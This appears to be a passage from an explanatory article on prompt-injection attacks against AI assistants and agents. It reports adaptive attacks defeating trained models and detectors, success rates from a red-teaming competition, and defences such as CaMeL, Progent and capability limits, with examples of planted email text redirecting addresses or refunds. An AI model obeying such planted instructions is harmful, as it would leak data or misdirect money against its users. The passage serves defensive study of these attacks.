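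Training on examples of attacks did no better. The adaptive attack raised the success rate against MetaSecAlign, a model trained to ignore planted instructions, from 2% to 96%. It also beat four separate detectors that screen text for injections, three of them more than 90% of the time and the fourth 71% of the time. In the detector test, the attacker saw the detector's confidence score after each attempt, which a real service would probably hide. But human attackers with limited feedback collectively succeeded in every one of a selected set of scenarios, while the automated attack succeeded in 69%.

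According to the paper, this is because these models trained on a fixed collection of attacks, an approach that had already failed for image classifiers. GPT-Red instead keeps finding new attacks during training, as adversarial training does for images, but it uses a trained attacker rather than the gradient to find them.

OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, which worked much better than the earlier defences. In the competition scenarios, fewer than 4% of GPT-Red's attacks on the new model succeeded. GPT-5.6 also resisted every attack in a set that people had written for the competition, although one was mistakenly graded as a success at first. In direct prompt injection, it failed on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's attacks. OpenAI reports that the model lost no ordinary ability, whereas robust image classifiers lose accuracy.

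GPT-5.6 did less well on harder tests. Wallace and colleagues held back GPT-Red's strongest attacks, some datasets and all agentic coding tasks, and the model withstood from just over 50% to 89% of the attacks, depending on the group. Grading errors may explain some of the shortfall.

The order of training also favoured GPT-5.6. GPT-Red had trained against models up to GPT-5.5, and GPT-5.6 then trained on GPT-Red's attacks. In the final test, GPT-Red could adapt its messages to GPT-5.6 but hadn't trained against it. A fairer test of an attacker who moves second would be to train GPT-Red further against the finished GPT-5.6, or to use an attacker that GPT-5.6's developers had never seen. However, the tests left out the other protections around OpenAI's products, so a real attacker would face more obstacles.

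The risk can also be high even when each attempt is unlikely to succeed, because an attacker can keep trying. In Dziemian and colleagues' competition, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. Attempts succeeded least often against Claude Opus 4.5 (0.5%) and most often against Gemini 2.5 Pro (8.5%). If attempts were independent, an attacker would have an even chance of success after about 138 attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 and eight against Gemini 2.5 Pro. These rates include trial runs that participants never submitted for judging. Of the attacks they did submit, about 13% succeeded across all models.

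Narisetty and colleagues cite another test of Claude Opus 4.5, in which an adaptive attack program targeted coding assistants. It succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. The failure rate may not be climbing toward certainty, as they describe it. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the rate after a hundred would be about 99%. The observed rate is much lower, probably because some situations are easy to exploit and others very hard. A developer could learn more by finding out which situations are easy to exploit than from the average rate.

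Dziemian and colleagues call their results an upper bound on vulnerability to single-turn attacks, because participants knew more than real attackers usually would. GPT-Red later succeeded in many more of the same scenarios, which shows that the bound was too low. The weaknesses found in a contest don't rule out others that better attackers would find. OpenAI has said that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

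### Limiting what the assistant may do

The other family of defences assumes that planted text will sometimes mislead the model, and restricts what happens next. CaMeL, a design published in 2025, splits the assistant in two. *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains the mechanism. Suppose a user asks the assistant to send the March report to the address in Anna's latest email:

1. A planning model sees only the user's request and writes a short program: find the email, extract the address, send the report.
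2. A second model, which has no tools, reads the email and returns an address.
3. An ordinary program carries out the plan and records that the address came from an email.
4. Before sending, it checks a rule on whether the report may go to an address from that source.

Text planted in the email can't add a step to the plan, because the planner never reads it. But it can still make the second model return the attacker's address, and the rule in the fourth step is meant to catch that.

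On AgentDojo, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an unprotected assistant, and no injection within its threat model succeeded. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes the loss of usefulness as comparatively modest. The increase in token use is larger. Narisetty and colleagues report about 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens. The design is also less suited to some tasks. For example, if a user asks the assistant to do whatever a colleague's email requests, the planner can't write the plan without knowing what the email contains.

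Progent, another system, checks each tool call against rules written for the task, without splitting the assistant into parts. It reduced attack success on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%. Narisetty and colleagues warn that such figures mostly come from fixed attacks, which had also made the earlier defences look strong. They therefore tested Progent on a small open model with an adaptive attack, meaning one designed with the defence in mind. Ordinary attacks succeeded 25.8% of the time without Progent and 4.2% with it, while the adaptive attack succeeded 2.6% of the time. The adaptive attack was probably weak, since it did worse than the ordinary ones and used a single handwritten template. The result is encouraging, but a stronger attack could still get past the rules more often.

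*INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark from October, found much less benefit. Its researchers adapted Progent and a CaMeL-style control to a coding assistant that types free-form commands. Neither control reduced successful attacks by more than chance could explain, though a defence built into the model did help. Progent also cut the assistant's usefulness by 64% to 75% on three of the four models measured. The researchers caution that their results for the two controls apply to their own adaptations, not to every version of the two systems. One likely difficulty is that rules are much harder to write for typed commands than for a tool that only sends email. A single command can do almost anything, so a rule loose enough for programming may also let an attack through.

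Checks can also run in the operating system. *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026) argues for this because a defence inside the model cannot control what the computer does once planted text has got through. But any such system needs information about which actions the user wanted and which text to trust. Most designs trust whatever the user types, so if a user copies a paragraph from a web page into the request, any instructions planted in it are trusted as if the user had written them.

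The simplest restriction is to remove a capability. After EchoLeak, a security specialist quoted by SC Media recommended that companies stop assistants like Copilot from reading external email. This would block the attack, but a salesperson could no longer use the assistant to summarise customers' messages. Narrower rules preserve more useful functions. The marketplace could let its assistant send refunds only to the account that made the original payment. The seller's planted paragraph could then no longer redirect the money, even if the model obeyed it, but it could still make the summary of the complaint unfairly favourable to the seller.
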